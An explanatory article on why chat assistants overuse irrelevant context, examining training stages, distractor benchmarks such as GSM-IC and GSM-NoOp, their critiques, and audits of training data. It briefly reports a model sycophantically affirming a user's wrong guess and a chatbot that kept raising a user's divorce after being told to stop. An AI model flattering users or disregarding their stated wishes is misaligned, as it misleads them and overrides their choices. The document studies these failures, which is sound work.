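# Instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning tasks as a source of the assumption that all context matters

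## How chat assistants are trained, and the argument about their training prompts

A chat assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a large network of numerical weights that predicts what text comes next from the text it receives. Everything the model receives before it answers is its context, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer, documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and notes the software has stored about the user. A fact or passage in the context that has no bearing on the right answer is a distractor. Assistants often use distractors anyway, working them into a calculation or raising them in advice where they don't belong.

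One explanation for the assumption that all context matters is that models learn it from their training prompts. People wrote most of those prompts for a purpose, and such prompts seldom include irrelevant facts. A model trained on many of them may therefore learn to use everything it is given. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in stages, and the explanation has to be judged with those stages in mind because the prompts and the standard of success change from one to the next.

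### From text prediction to assistant

A small arithmetic problem helps compare the stages. Julie has to give a speech that lasts between 30 and 45 minutes, and she speaks at 150 words a minute. How many words should she write? She should write between 30 × 150 = 4,500 and 45 × 150 = 6,750 words.

Developers begin by training a base model only to continue text. They run the network over a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Nobody writes prompts for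 this stage. People wrote the text for other people, and the procedure favours only accurate prediction.

Anthropic's tutorial *parametric memory and context* describes a model's factual knowledge as a side-effect of learning to predict text. It calls this knowledge parametric memory because the facts sit in the model's weights, or parameters. The tutorial also has an exercise in which Claude, Anthropic's model, cannot answer a question from training alone, and the question becomes easier once the user adds some context. A model that ignored its context would be nearly useless, so developers have good reason to teach models to use it, and trouble with distractors is a downside of that skill.

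A base model is awkward to ask for help because it predicts how a page will continue. After Julie's problem it may write the answer, but it may as easily write four multiple-choice options or the next exercise on the worksheet, since some pages continue in those ways.

Instruction tuning deals with this. Developers pair prompts with good responses and train the model further to predict each response from its prompt. The penalty works as before, though developers usually count it only on the tokens of the response. Contractors write some of the prompts from scratch, following a brief. Researchers make others by fitting old test questions, translations and reading exercises into templates. Language models can generate more in bulk, and companies may also use requests from real users. This stage uses no reward, and training moves the model toward the reference response, whatever that response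 is like. In Julie's case, the reference response multiplies 30 by 150 and 45 by 150, so its calculation uses every number in the prompt.

Preference training comes next. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, which can come from the same sources as before, and a person or another model picks the better one. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score each response. If responses A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices, then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. This stage therefore rewards whatever raters tend to like.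 That includes correctness where they can check it, and it can also include tone, thoroughness and the impression that the assistant has paid attention to the person asking.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers change a model's weights in big chunks before release, and that a user who tells the model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change them. A complaint presumably doesn't change them either, though it may still steer the conversation in which the user makes it. If training has left a model with a bad habit in its use of context, the habit stays until the developer trains the model again.

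The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team and later directed AI at Tesla, called it the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 in a review of the year, excerpted by Willison (2025). The prompts are problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a request for code that must pass a set of tests. Some come from existing exams and contests, and developers commission or generate others. The model attempts a problem, often many times. An automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. Karpathy reports that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations.

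In the simplest form, the model gets an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A check on Julie's problem would compare the model's range with 4,500 to 6,750. It would give the same mark to a clean multiplication and to muddled reasoning that happened to reach the right range.

In practice, companies mix and repeat these stages. They seldom publish their training prompts, so outsiders studying them mostly rely on open datasets, which may differ from the private ones.

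### An idle fact

If the problem also mentioned that Julie's class has 28 pupils, the answer would still be 4,500 to 6,750 words. A human reader might briefly wonder why the class size was there and then ignore it.

A model that uses the number can give a badly wrong answer that looks competent because each step of the arithmetic is correct. It might set aside one minute per pupil for questions, which takes 28 minutes out of the slot and leaves Julie 2 to 17 minutes of talking, or 300 to 2,550 words. In a milder failure, the model gives the right range but adds an unrequested paragraph on holding the attention of a room of 28.

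An automatic check during training would mark the 300-to-2,550 answer wrong but pass the answer with the extra paragraph, because it tests only the range. A human rater might find the extra paragraph thoughtful or might consider it padding, so preference training could encourage or discourage such paragraphs, depending on the raters and their instructions.

The check can penalize a model for misusing an irrelevant fact only if some training problems contain irrelevant facts. Julie's original problem has none, so a model that uses every number gives the same answer and earns the same reward as a model that picks out the numbers it needs.

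### The argument in four premises

Generalised from Julie to the whole of training, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training prompts are purposive. Their authors chose each detail to obtain a particular response, so nearly everything in them bears on that response.
2. Training on such prompts teaches a model to use whatever its context contains.
3. This comes on top of what the model had already learned from ordinary text.
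4. The habit carries over to prompts that nobody wrote in this way.

The argument is that assistants overuse irrelevant facts partly because of the prompts they were trained on. They treat every fact in their context as something the answer should use.

Each premise could fail on its own, and testing each requires different evidence. The first is about data, so researchers can test it by counting how many examples in a training set fit it. It looks strongest for exam questions and for prompts that contractors wrote to a brief. It looks weaker for requests from real users, who paste in whole emails and tell the assistant more than it needs, and it fails for any training set into which developers have deliberately mixed irrelevant documents.

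Most of the difficulty is with the second premise. Even if everything in every training prompt were there for a purpose, a model would not have to learn to use everything, because "use whatever is there" and "use what bears on the question" fit such prompts equally well. Something else would have to determine which rule it learns, perhaps which one is easier for the network to learn or which one the base model already tended to follow. A defender of the argument has to show that models end up nearer the first rule. An opponent can reply that a capable model learns what a speech's length depends on, and uses that knowledge to leave the pupils out.

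People who write ordinary text also tend to mention things for a reason. A worksheet that gives the size of a class, for example, usually goes on to ask something about it. A base model may therefore have already learned the relevance assumption, and if so, the later stages of training may have added little or nothing. The third premise implies that assistants rely on idle facts more than the base models they were made from, and this difference could be measured. If there were no difference, assistants would still overuse idle facts, but their training prompts would not be to blame.

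The fourth premise extends the argument from training to use. When software attaches a page of notes about a user to every question the user asks, nobody has chosen those notes for that question. The argument holds only if the model treats them as if somebody had. But a model could learn to tell chosen context from automatically attached notes, particularly if its developer trained it on prompts with stored notes and rewarded it for ignoring most of them.

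### Who has made parts of the argument

In March 2026, Karpathy complained that stored memories seem to distract language models, with a single question from two months earlier coming up repeatedly as though it were one of his deep interests. He called this "trying too hard" and meant the criticism to apply to all language models with personalisation.

Other users have had the same experience. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a future trip. The chatbot later brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. He told it to stop opining about the divorce, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it". The article also describes chatbots using stored facts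 that are out of date or about somebody else, such as one that took a parent's question about a child's ADHD to be about the parent. Those cases are weaker evidence here, because a model could make such mistakes without any habit of using everything. Del Rosario's case is closer to Julie's 28 pupils, because the fact was true and the requests did not call for it. It is still one man's report, and it can't show where the behaviour came from.

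A second remark on the cause appears in AI Builders Digest (2026), a newsletter that condenses posts by people in the industry. It paraphrases Karpathy as saying that language models overfit to whatever is in their context, and that they probably developed this bias in training, where the relevant information is present. That is close to the second premise, but a single line of paraphrase is weak evidence that the explanation is his. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it doesn't imply the first premise, because a training prompt can contain a good deal of irrelevant material along with the relevant information.

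In a thread answering Karpathy, a writer who posts as @deepfates argued that what companies call memory is mostly stuffing documents into the context, according to the summary in *Ingest* (2026), a set of critical notes on the thread. On this view, the stuffed facts work like Chekhov's gun, the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later. (Anthropic has used the same image in a caveat about its own staged safety tests.) @deepfates also argued that an AI agent acts with more confidence in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, because all the text in its context means something. With an ordinary user, the agent has to cope with a jumble of custom instructions, memories, prompts and tools that may contradict one another.

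The terminal in this comparison resembles a purposive prompt and the jumble resembles the prompts of the fourth premise, so the observation fits the argument. *Ingest* raises two objections. First, nobody in the thread tests whether a model assumes that a stray fact must matter, and irrelevant text may do harm simply by diluting the model's attention. Second, besides better context, work in a terminal brings quicker feedback and clearer criteria for success, and either could explain the confidence.

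## What it means to assume that all context matters

A model makes the relevance assumption when it treats every fact in the prompt as something its answer should use. For example, it might subtract 28 minutes from the length of Julie's speech because her class has 28 pupils. The word "assumption" describes how the model answers and doesn't imply that it has an opinion about why people put things in prompts.

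A fact is a distractor if removing it leaves the right answer unchanged, so whether it is one depends on the question. The size of Julie's class is a distractor for the question she asked. If she asked how many handouts to print, the answer would depend on her having 28 pupils, and her speaking rate would be the distractor.

### Habits that look similar

Several other habits lead to similar mistakes, and a model can have any of them without making the relevance assumption.

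A model makes the sufficiency assumption when it treats the supplied facts as enough to reach an answer. Suppose Julie's problem mentions the 28 pupils and says that the head teacher will introduce her during the slot, but not how long the introduction will take. A model that answers 4,500 to 6,750 words has rightly ignored the pupils, but it should have asked about the length of the introduction. Another model might refuse to give a figure until Julie says how many minutes of questions each pupil will get. That model didn't treat the facts as sufficient, but it assumed that the class size must affect the answer.

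Context reliance means preferring information in the context to what the model learned in training. Suppose the problem gives Julie's speaking rate as 400 words a minute, far faster than a normal speech. A model that relies on its context multiplies by 400 and answers 12,000 to 18,000 words, and it can do so while ignoring the pupils. A model that instead uses a typical rate of 150 can still subtract a minute for each pupil.

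Using a fact is also different from accepting it as true. A model might warn Julie that 400 is probably a typing error and still calculate with it because she gave that figure. It might also accept that there are 28 pupils but not use that number. Distractors are often true, as the detail about Brian Del Rosario's separation was.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the model can't tell which facts matter. One way to check is to have it sort the facts before it solves the problem. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) did this with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*. They used school maths problems from the GSM-IC dataset, each containing one irrelevant sentence on the same topic as the problem. The model got 51.7% right when it answered directly, and 61.3% when it first rewrote each problem to keep only the relevant text and then answered from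 the rewrite.

In one of these problems, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. When the model answered directly, it included the books in an equation about candy and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces. When it rewrote the problem before answering, it left Max out and got the right answer, 25.

So the model could recognise some of the distractors that it otherwise used, and an inability to recognise them can't explain all of its errors. That inability may still explain many of the errors, since 61.3% is a low score for school arithmetic. The instruction to rewrite also told the model to look for irrelevant text, which it might seldom do unasked.

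### Hard cases

With long passages, the assumption that all context matters has to be a matter of degree. The model uses more of the text than the question calls for, but not necessarily every sentence. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested two OpenAI models on questions about reports of American football games, where most plays are irrelevant to any one question. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, from about 70%, so the models were presumably already ignoring most of each report.

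A model can also use the wrong fact without assuming that all context matters. One of these questions asks for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. The solution printed in the paper adds 9 yards to 12, but the 9 yards come from a fumble return, which football statistics don't count as a run. A model could make that mistake by misunderstanding football.

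A user profile that mentions an occupation is harder to judge, because the same fact can matter to some requests and not to others. If the user is a nurse, that doesn't affect how long to boil an egg. It may matter to a plan for better sleep, since many nurses work nights, and it might change the vocabulary of an answer about a drug without changing the facts. Advice often has no single right answer to compare, so the removal test becomes a judgement about whether a good adviser would say something different without the fact. Even by this looser test, an assistant shouldn't open its egg instructions with a remark about long shifts.

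The removal test has a flaw when the context includes a hint. Weston and Sukhbaatar used trivia questions with a doubtful opinion added. One asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar, and the user thought it was Johnny Depp but wasn't sure. LLaMA-2-70B-chat congratulated the user and described Depp's part in the band. The answer is Keanu Reeves with or without the hint, so the test classifies the hint as a distractor. But a guess is evidence, and a solver who didn't know the answer would be sensible to consider it. The model scored 82.0% on the plain questions and 62.8% with the opinions added, but it did better than on the plain questions when the user's suggestion was right. Its mistake with Depp was to give a doubtful claim too much weight. Researchers call this kind of agreement with the user sycophancy. It is a separate problem, and hints are a poor test of the relevance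 assumption.

The same sentence can also reach the model by different routes. Weston and Sukhbaatar show three models a remark that Saratoga is a city in California with many parks, followed by a question about where Sam Liccardo, then mayor of San Jose, was born. All three answered Saratoga. When the remark was about Sunnyvale, they answered Sunnyvale. (The remarks don't give his birthplace, so the models were also treating the supplied facts as sufficient.) If a person typed the remark just before the question, a reader might fairly suppose it was meant to help. A retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and pastes the results into the context, would include the remark only because its words resembled those of the question. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases but much harder to excuse in the second. Unless something in the context marks where the remark came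 from, the model receives identical text and can't treat the two cases differently.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers usually measure how much a model's accuracy falls when they add a distractor, an irrelevant fact, to the same problems. Some instead divide the score with the distractor by the score without it, which shows how much of its original accuracy the model keeps. The other measure is the share of answers in which the distractor enters the calculation or the advice, which researchers find by reading the answers.

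The drop in accuracy can differ widely from the share of answers that use the distractor. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 problems like Julie's, but only 80 after someone adds the size of the class. Accuracy has fallen by 15 points. If 10 of the 20 wrong answers deduct time for the pupils, and 25 of the 80 right answers include an unrequested paragraph about holding a class's attention, then 35% of the answers use the distractor.

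The fall in accuracy doesn't count those 25 paragraphs, and it includes errors in which the model never used the distractor. Shi and colleagues give an example of such an error, in a problem where Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and the model has to work out what she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. They added a sentence saying that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one version of the prompt, the model used the 10 months and answered $960. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, which is wrong but uses nothing from the added sentence.

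A fall in accuracy could also come from the added sentence's length rather than its meaning. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these with matched sets of problems. One set has an added remark that seems to matter, and another has a filler remark of the same length containing the same numbers. Any difference in accuracy between them should come from how the model interprets the remark. In a further check, filler without any digits changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning. This is some evidence against the objection in *Ingest* that irrelevant text may do harm just by diluting the model's attention, at least for a sentence or so in a short problem, but it is little evidence about pages of stored notes.

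Counting the answers that use the distractor has its own problems. Someone has to decide what counts as use, since an answer may mention the 28 pupils only to say that they don't matter. An irrelevant fact can also affect an answer without appearing in its wording, as perhaps happened with Maria's $96. And neither measure shows whether a sensible reader would have used the fact too. Most of the argument over GSM-NoOp, the better known of the two main tests, is about that question.

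### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues published GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) in 2023. They observed that most existing benchmarks contained only relevant information, as exam problems do, whereas everyday problems come with facts that may or may not matter. They also cited psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even adults worse at solving problems.

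The researchers began with GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. They chose 100 problems from its training portion that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. The sentence could be on or off topic, name a stranger or someone connected with a person in the problem, and contain a number close to those in the problem or very different from them. These variations produced 58,052 problems, and the researchers checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers. To save money, they tested the models on a random sample of 4,000.

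In one example, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. Adding that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago doesn't change the answer.

With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with distractors. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, solved 80.0% and 68.4%. Code-davinci-002 solved every sampled version for only 6 of the 100 original problems.

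That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because the sample has about 40 versions of each original. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only about 13% of the originals. The best method had the model split each problem into smaller ones, attempt it 20 times and take the most common answer. It got 93.4% of the versions right and solved 45 of the originals in every version. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved only about 7 in every version, so most of the errors must have come from particular problems.

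Code-davinci-002 scored 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on-topic. The researchers had chosen problems that the models could already solve, so almost any change of wording might have lowered the scores a little, which may partly explain the result with off-topic sentences. The further drop with on-topic sentences is better evidence that the models were treating plausible facts as part of the problem.

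Adding an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised code-davinci-002's score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Instead giving it a worked example that contained a distractor raised the score to 76.8%. Neither change altered the model's weights, so the model must already have had some ability to leave out irrelevant facts.

In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that the distractors in GSM-IC are too easy to spot. Claire's father, for instance, appears nowhere else in the problem. Their own distractors must concern things already in the story, be numerically connected to them, and contain no phrase like "but he doesn't buy any" that reveals they are irrelevant. In one of their problems, Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, and eats them all. The distractor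 is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. He eats 48 slices, and a careful reader has no reason to use the medium pizza.

### GSM-NoOp and the objection to it

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary, and generated 50 versions of each. For GSM-NoOp, they added an on-topic remark that seems to matter but doesn't affect the answer. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) In the best known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

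All 25 models did worse with the added remarks. The scores below compare the templated problems with and without them.

| Model | Without the remark (%) | With the remark (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
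| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Even o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, made mistakes of this kind. It was asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The correct answer is $291, but the model reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

Worked examples helped less than they had on GSM-IC. When eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, preceded each GSM-NoOp problem, the stronger models hardly improved, though some weaker ones did. Eight examples whose solutions ignored such remarks didn't change Llama-3-8B's accuracy and slightly lowered Phi-3's. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching patterns from training data that "included only necessary information". This is a conjecture, since they didn't examine that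 data, but it agrees with the first two premises of the argument about training prompts.

Much of the criticism of the paper is about the smaller falls in accuracy, which appeared when only names and numbers changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, argue that most of these could be due to chance or harder arithmetic. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) likewise finds a significant effect in only 8 of 20 models, but it doesn't cover the added remarks. Ivanova and colleagues do cover them, and find the fall on GSM-NoOp highly significant. They suggest telling the models that some of the information might be irrelevant, to see how much of the fall remains.

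The more serious objection is that the remarks aren't clearly irrelevant. Somebody who mentions five small kiwis in a maths problem presumably has a reason, perhaps that the small ones don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) makes this case with a new experiment. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 templated problems and kept the 945 usable ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of those to be truly irrelevant.

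On the unfiltered problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, it fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. With so few problems, a score around 95% has a margin of error of about four points, so a small real fall could have gone undetected, though one as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points would have shown up.

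The filtering removed some very bad distractors. One was a statement that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which changes his score, so a model that used it would have been right. But the filter also removed a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before. Much like the inflation in Liam's problem, this is something a shopper asked for today's bill would ignore. The models coped with the surviving distractors, which weren't all trivial. One was a bulk discount that applied only to larger orders.

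A language model, GPT-5.5, decided which distractors were ambiguous. If it has the relevance assumption too, it will tend to label as ambiguous the same remarks that the other models would use, and filtering out those remarks would make the fall disappear whether or not the models were reading the problems sensibly. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors where GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and their agreement beyond chance was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection. Human judges who didn't know how the models had answered would give a more reliable test of which distractors were ambiguous.

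The two sides disagree less about the relevance assumption, though, than they seem to. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends the models by saying that they reasonably took the remarks as meant to affect the answer, since the questioner would otherwise have had no reason to mention them. This is the relevance assumption, with a justification similar to the philosopher Paul Grice's view that listeners expect what a speaker says to be relevant. GSM-NoOp is therefore fairly good evidence that models use a remark if they can find a way to, but poor evidence that they can't reason, which is what its creators wanted to show.

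### More recent results

The GSM-IC scores above come from models several years old, and models have since become much better at school arithmetic. The 2026 results on problems in the style of GSM-NoOp suggest that newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant fact. They still tended to use remarks that could be read as either relevant or irrelevant, and stored notes about a user often contain such remarks.

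Other evidence is less favourable to newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) is a set of maths problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8. Its two best performers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, both lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the problems contained two distractors, and DeepSeek V3 did worse than Gemini when there were more. In the sample answers, the models change their reasoning to fit the added details. The test covers only part of the set, and, as with GSM-NoOp, a badly worded distractor can change the right answer. Accuracy falls similarly outside arithmetic on NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant material to several kinds of task.

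## How much irrelevant material training prompts contain

Counting the facts in training prompts that the answers didn't need could settle the first premise, that the details in those prompts serve a purpose. But developers who describe their training data usually report only how many prompts came from each source. The evidence therefore has to come from sample prompts, the filters developers applied, and a few experiments that measured something related.

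### An audit that deletes one fact at a time

The removal test that defines a distractor can also be used to audit a training set for irrelevant material. An auditor draws a random sample of prompts, lists the facts in each, and deletes them one at a time, restoring each fact before deleting the next. A fact is irrelevant if the answer can still be derived from the others.

With the 28 pupils added, Julie's problem states four facts.

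| Deleted fact | What the remaining facts give | Idle? |
|---|---|---|
| The speech lasts at least 30 minutes | At most 6,750 words, with no minimum | No |
| The speech lasts at most 45 minutes | At least 4,500 words, with no maximum | No |
| Julie speaks at 150 words a minute | No word count | No |
| Her class has 28 pupils | 4,500 to 6,750 words | Yes |

For a whole training set, the auditor can report the share of prompts with at least one idle fact and the share of all the supplied material that is idle. These shares can differ widely. If every prompt is a ten-sentence passage with a question about one sentence, all of the prompts contain idle material and 90% of the sentences are idle. If a set has 1,000 problems like Julie's and 50 of them mention the class size, 5% of the prompts contain an idle fact and under 2% of all the facts are idle.

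Facts that can substitute for each other need more care. Suppose Julie's problem also said that she takes two minutes to read a 300-word page. The problem could still be solved with either that fact or her speaking rate removed, but not with both removed, so an auditor who counted both as idle would overstate the amount of irrelevant material. The auditor can avoid this by leaving out each fact found to be idle before testing the next one.

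Conditions are also hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. In one problem from Yang and colleagues, Tina earns $18 an hour, with time and a half after eight hours, and loses $2 for transport on any shift shorter than four hours. She works ten hours a day for five days. Deleting the overtime rule changes her pay from $990 to $900, while deleting the transport rule changes nothing. But a solver has to compare ten hours with four to find out that the transport rule doesn't apply, so a model that considers such a condition and then drops it has not made a mistake.

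The auditor should also read the reference response, since the model learns to imitate it. The example trains the model to leave out an irrelevant fact if the response ignores the 28 pupils, and to use that fact if the response adds a paragraph on holding the attention of a room of 28.

### Prompts that people wrote

The training prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which came out before ChatGPT, are unusually well documented. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors write three kinds of prompts. For the first, the contractor invented a task. For the second, the contractor wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as tweets labelled positive or negative. The third kind matched uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

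To keep those applications anonymous, another contractor first turned them into vague, general tasks and took out anything specific to one applicant. That step would also have removed whatever a real business mentioned in passing, so these prompts probably fit the first premise well. The worked examples are harder to classify. The audit counts each earlier tweet as idle because a reader can usually label the last tweet without it, but together the earlier tweets show what kind of answer the author wants.

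Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised stage. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts that trained the reward model and all 31,144 in the reinforcement learning stage. Customers may have included more irrelevant facts, but Ouyang and colleagues took their prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and used none from customers' products in production. That probably excluded most prompts that software had assembled automatically, where irrelevant facts should be most common. They also removed training prompts that contained personally identifying information, and people who supply such details may well be the ones who tell an assistant more than it needs.

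Contractors then sorted the prompts by use. About 46% asked the model to write something, and such requests seldom contain irrelevant facts because each detail is a requirement. One sample prompt asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

Only 2.6% of the prompts asked a question about a supplied text, and 1.9% asked the model to extract something from one. Most of the text in these prompts can be irrelevant to the task. One example asks for the course titles in a table that also lists lecturers and rooms. The counts and average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues give for each use imply that these two uses made up about 5% of the prompts but 9% of the text. So even in 2022 the set gave the model a little practice at ignoring irrelevant text.

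### Passages with questions

FLAN, one of the best known sets of converted language tasks, pairs many tasks with written instructions. How much of the text matters depends on the task. Deciding whether a film review is favourable may require the whole review, but answering a reading-comprehension question usually requires only a sentence or two of the passage.

Developers still use this kind of data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions and answers written by another model. The collection made up 3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a stage between the main text-prediction training and instruction tuning, and a selection from FLAN made up another 5 billion. In a small trial, the Wikipedia collection raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points, with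 gains mostly on reading comprehension. Its documents average about 184 tokens, including the questions and answers, so each probably contains a few sentences of irrelevant text.

A later stage trained the model on documents of 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. One task was to count how many times particular common words occurred in a section. Deleting a sentence that contains none of those words doesn't change the count, so nearly all of the section is irrelevant by the audit's standard. The model still has to read the whole section to find out which sentences contain the words.

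In the same stage, the developers prevented the model from attending to any document other than the current one. Training sequences often contain several unrelated documents, and the developers were concerned that the others would distract the model. *Olmo 3* describes this masking only for the long-document stage. The earlier stages also packed documents together, so the model may have had to learn to ignore unrelated text next to the document it was continuing.

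Tasks like these are clear counter-examples to the first premise if it is meant to cover all training data, but they weaken the argument about assistants less. A passage followed by a question has a recognisable format, and most of the text obviously won't matter. A model could learn to search such passages for the relevant sentence and still assume that everything matters in a short message about somebody's speech.

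### Instructions that models wrote

Language models generated the prompts in many current instruction-tuning sets. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, work with two of these sets. Alpaca-GPT4 comes from Self-Instruct, in which a model writes new instructions and responses after seeing some examples. For WizardLM, a model rewrites simple prompts into harder tasks with several steps. This rewriting generally adds requirements that the response must satisfy, so there is little reason to expect irrelevant facts unless the model adds one by accident.

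Such sets contain many repetitive or poor examples, and researchers have developed ways to pick out the best ones. One common score divides the perplexity of the reference response given its prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a lower value means a more predictable response. A response with a perplexity of 12 on its own and 6 after its prompt scores 6 / 12 = 0.5. A higher score means that the prompt helped less, and developers consider such examples difficult and worth keeping. Other methods rate the complexity of the instruction, the quality of the response or the variety of the selection. Han and Huang instead favour examples that make related tasks easier when a model sees them as demonstrations. None of these scores measures whether the response needed each fact in the prompt.

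The perplexity score could be adapted into a quicker version of the audit, though. A program could delete one sentence from the prompt and recompute the perplexity of the reference response. If the perplexity didn't change, the sentence was irrelevant to that response. But the program would assume that the response was correct. If the response had a paragraph about the 28 pupils, deleting the class size would make that paragraph harder to predict, so the program would count the class size as necessary even though the task didn't require it.

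The closest published measurement estimates how much responses depend on the user's text, rather than how much of that text is irrelevant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, used a small model, TinyLlama, to score the examples in three widely used datasets. When a language model generates a token, each of its attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far. For each token of a response, the researchers added up the weight that each head in one middle layer gave to the user's text and kept the highest total. An example's score is the average of these totals over the response, so a two-token response with totals of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.7.

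They called an example context-dependent if its score exceeded a threshold, set at 0.6 for their main experiments. The table gives the share of examples that passed at 0.6 and at three other thresholds.

| Dataset | Instructions | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 331,722 | 14% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| UltraChat-200k | 657,794 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
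| WizardLM-70K | 57,523 | 34% | 23% | 13% | 6% |

ShareGPT contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share, while models generated the text of the other two. Most responses in all three depend little on facts the user supplied, at least by this measure. That makes sense for a request like "Who built the Statue of Liberty?", which contains no facts to use.

Low dependence on context doesn't show that prompts lack irrelevant facts. A prompt could score low because the user supplied no context, or because the user supplied a page of material that the response didn't use. Julie's problem would probably score about the same with or without the 28 pupils. The threshold is also arbitrary, and a weight in one layer of a small model is a rough guide to what a response needed.

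Still, the ratios affect how one should read the first premise. Most of these prompts may well contain no irrelevant facts, but only because they contain hardly any facts, so they give a model no practice at using supplied facts or ignoring them. The argument depends on the minority of prompts that do supply facts, so an audit should report its results for those separately. Wang and colleagues blame the shortage of context-dependent examples for a different problem, that models got worse at finding a sentence in a long text after instruction tuning.

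### Maths problems and SVAMP

Yang and colleagues state that most collections of word problems contain only the information needed to solve them, but they give no count. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) provide some indirect evidence from tests of the specialised solvers that preceded chat assistants. These neural networks learned to turn a story into an equation from two collections, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218 problems).

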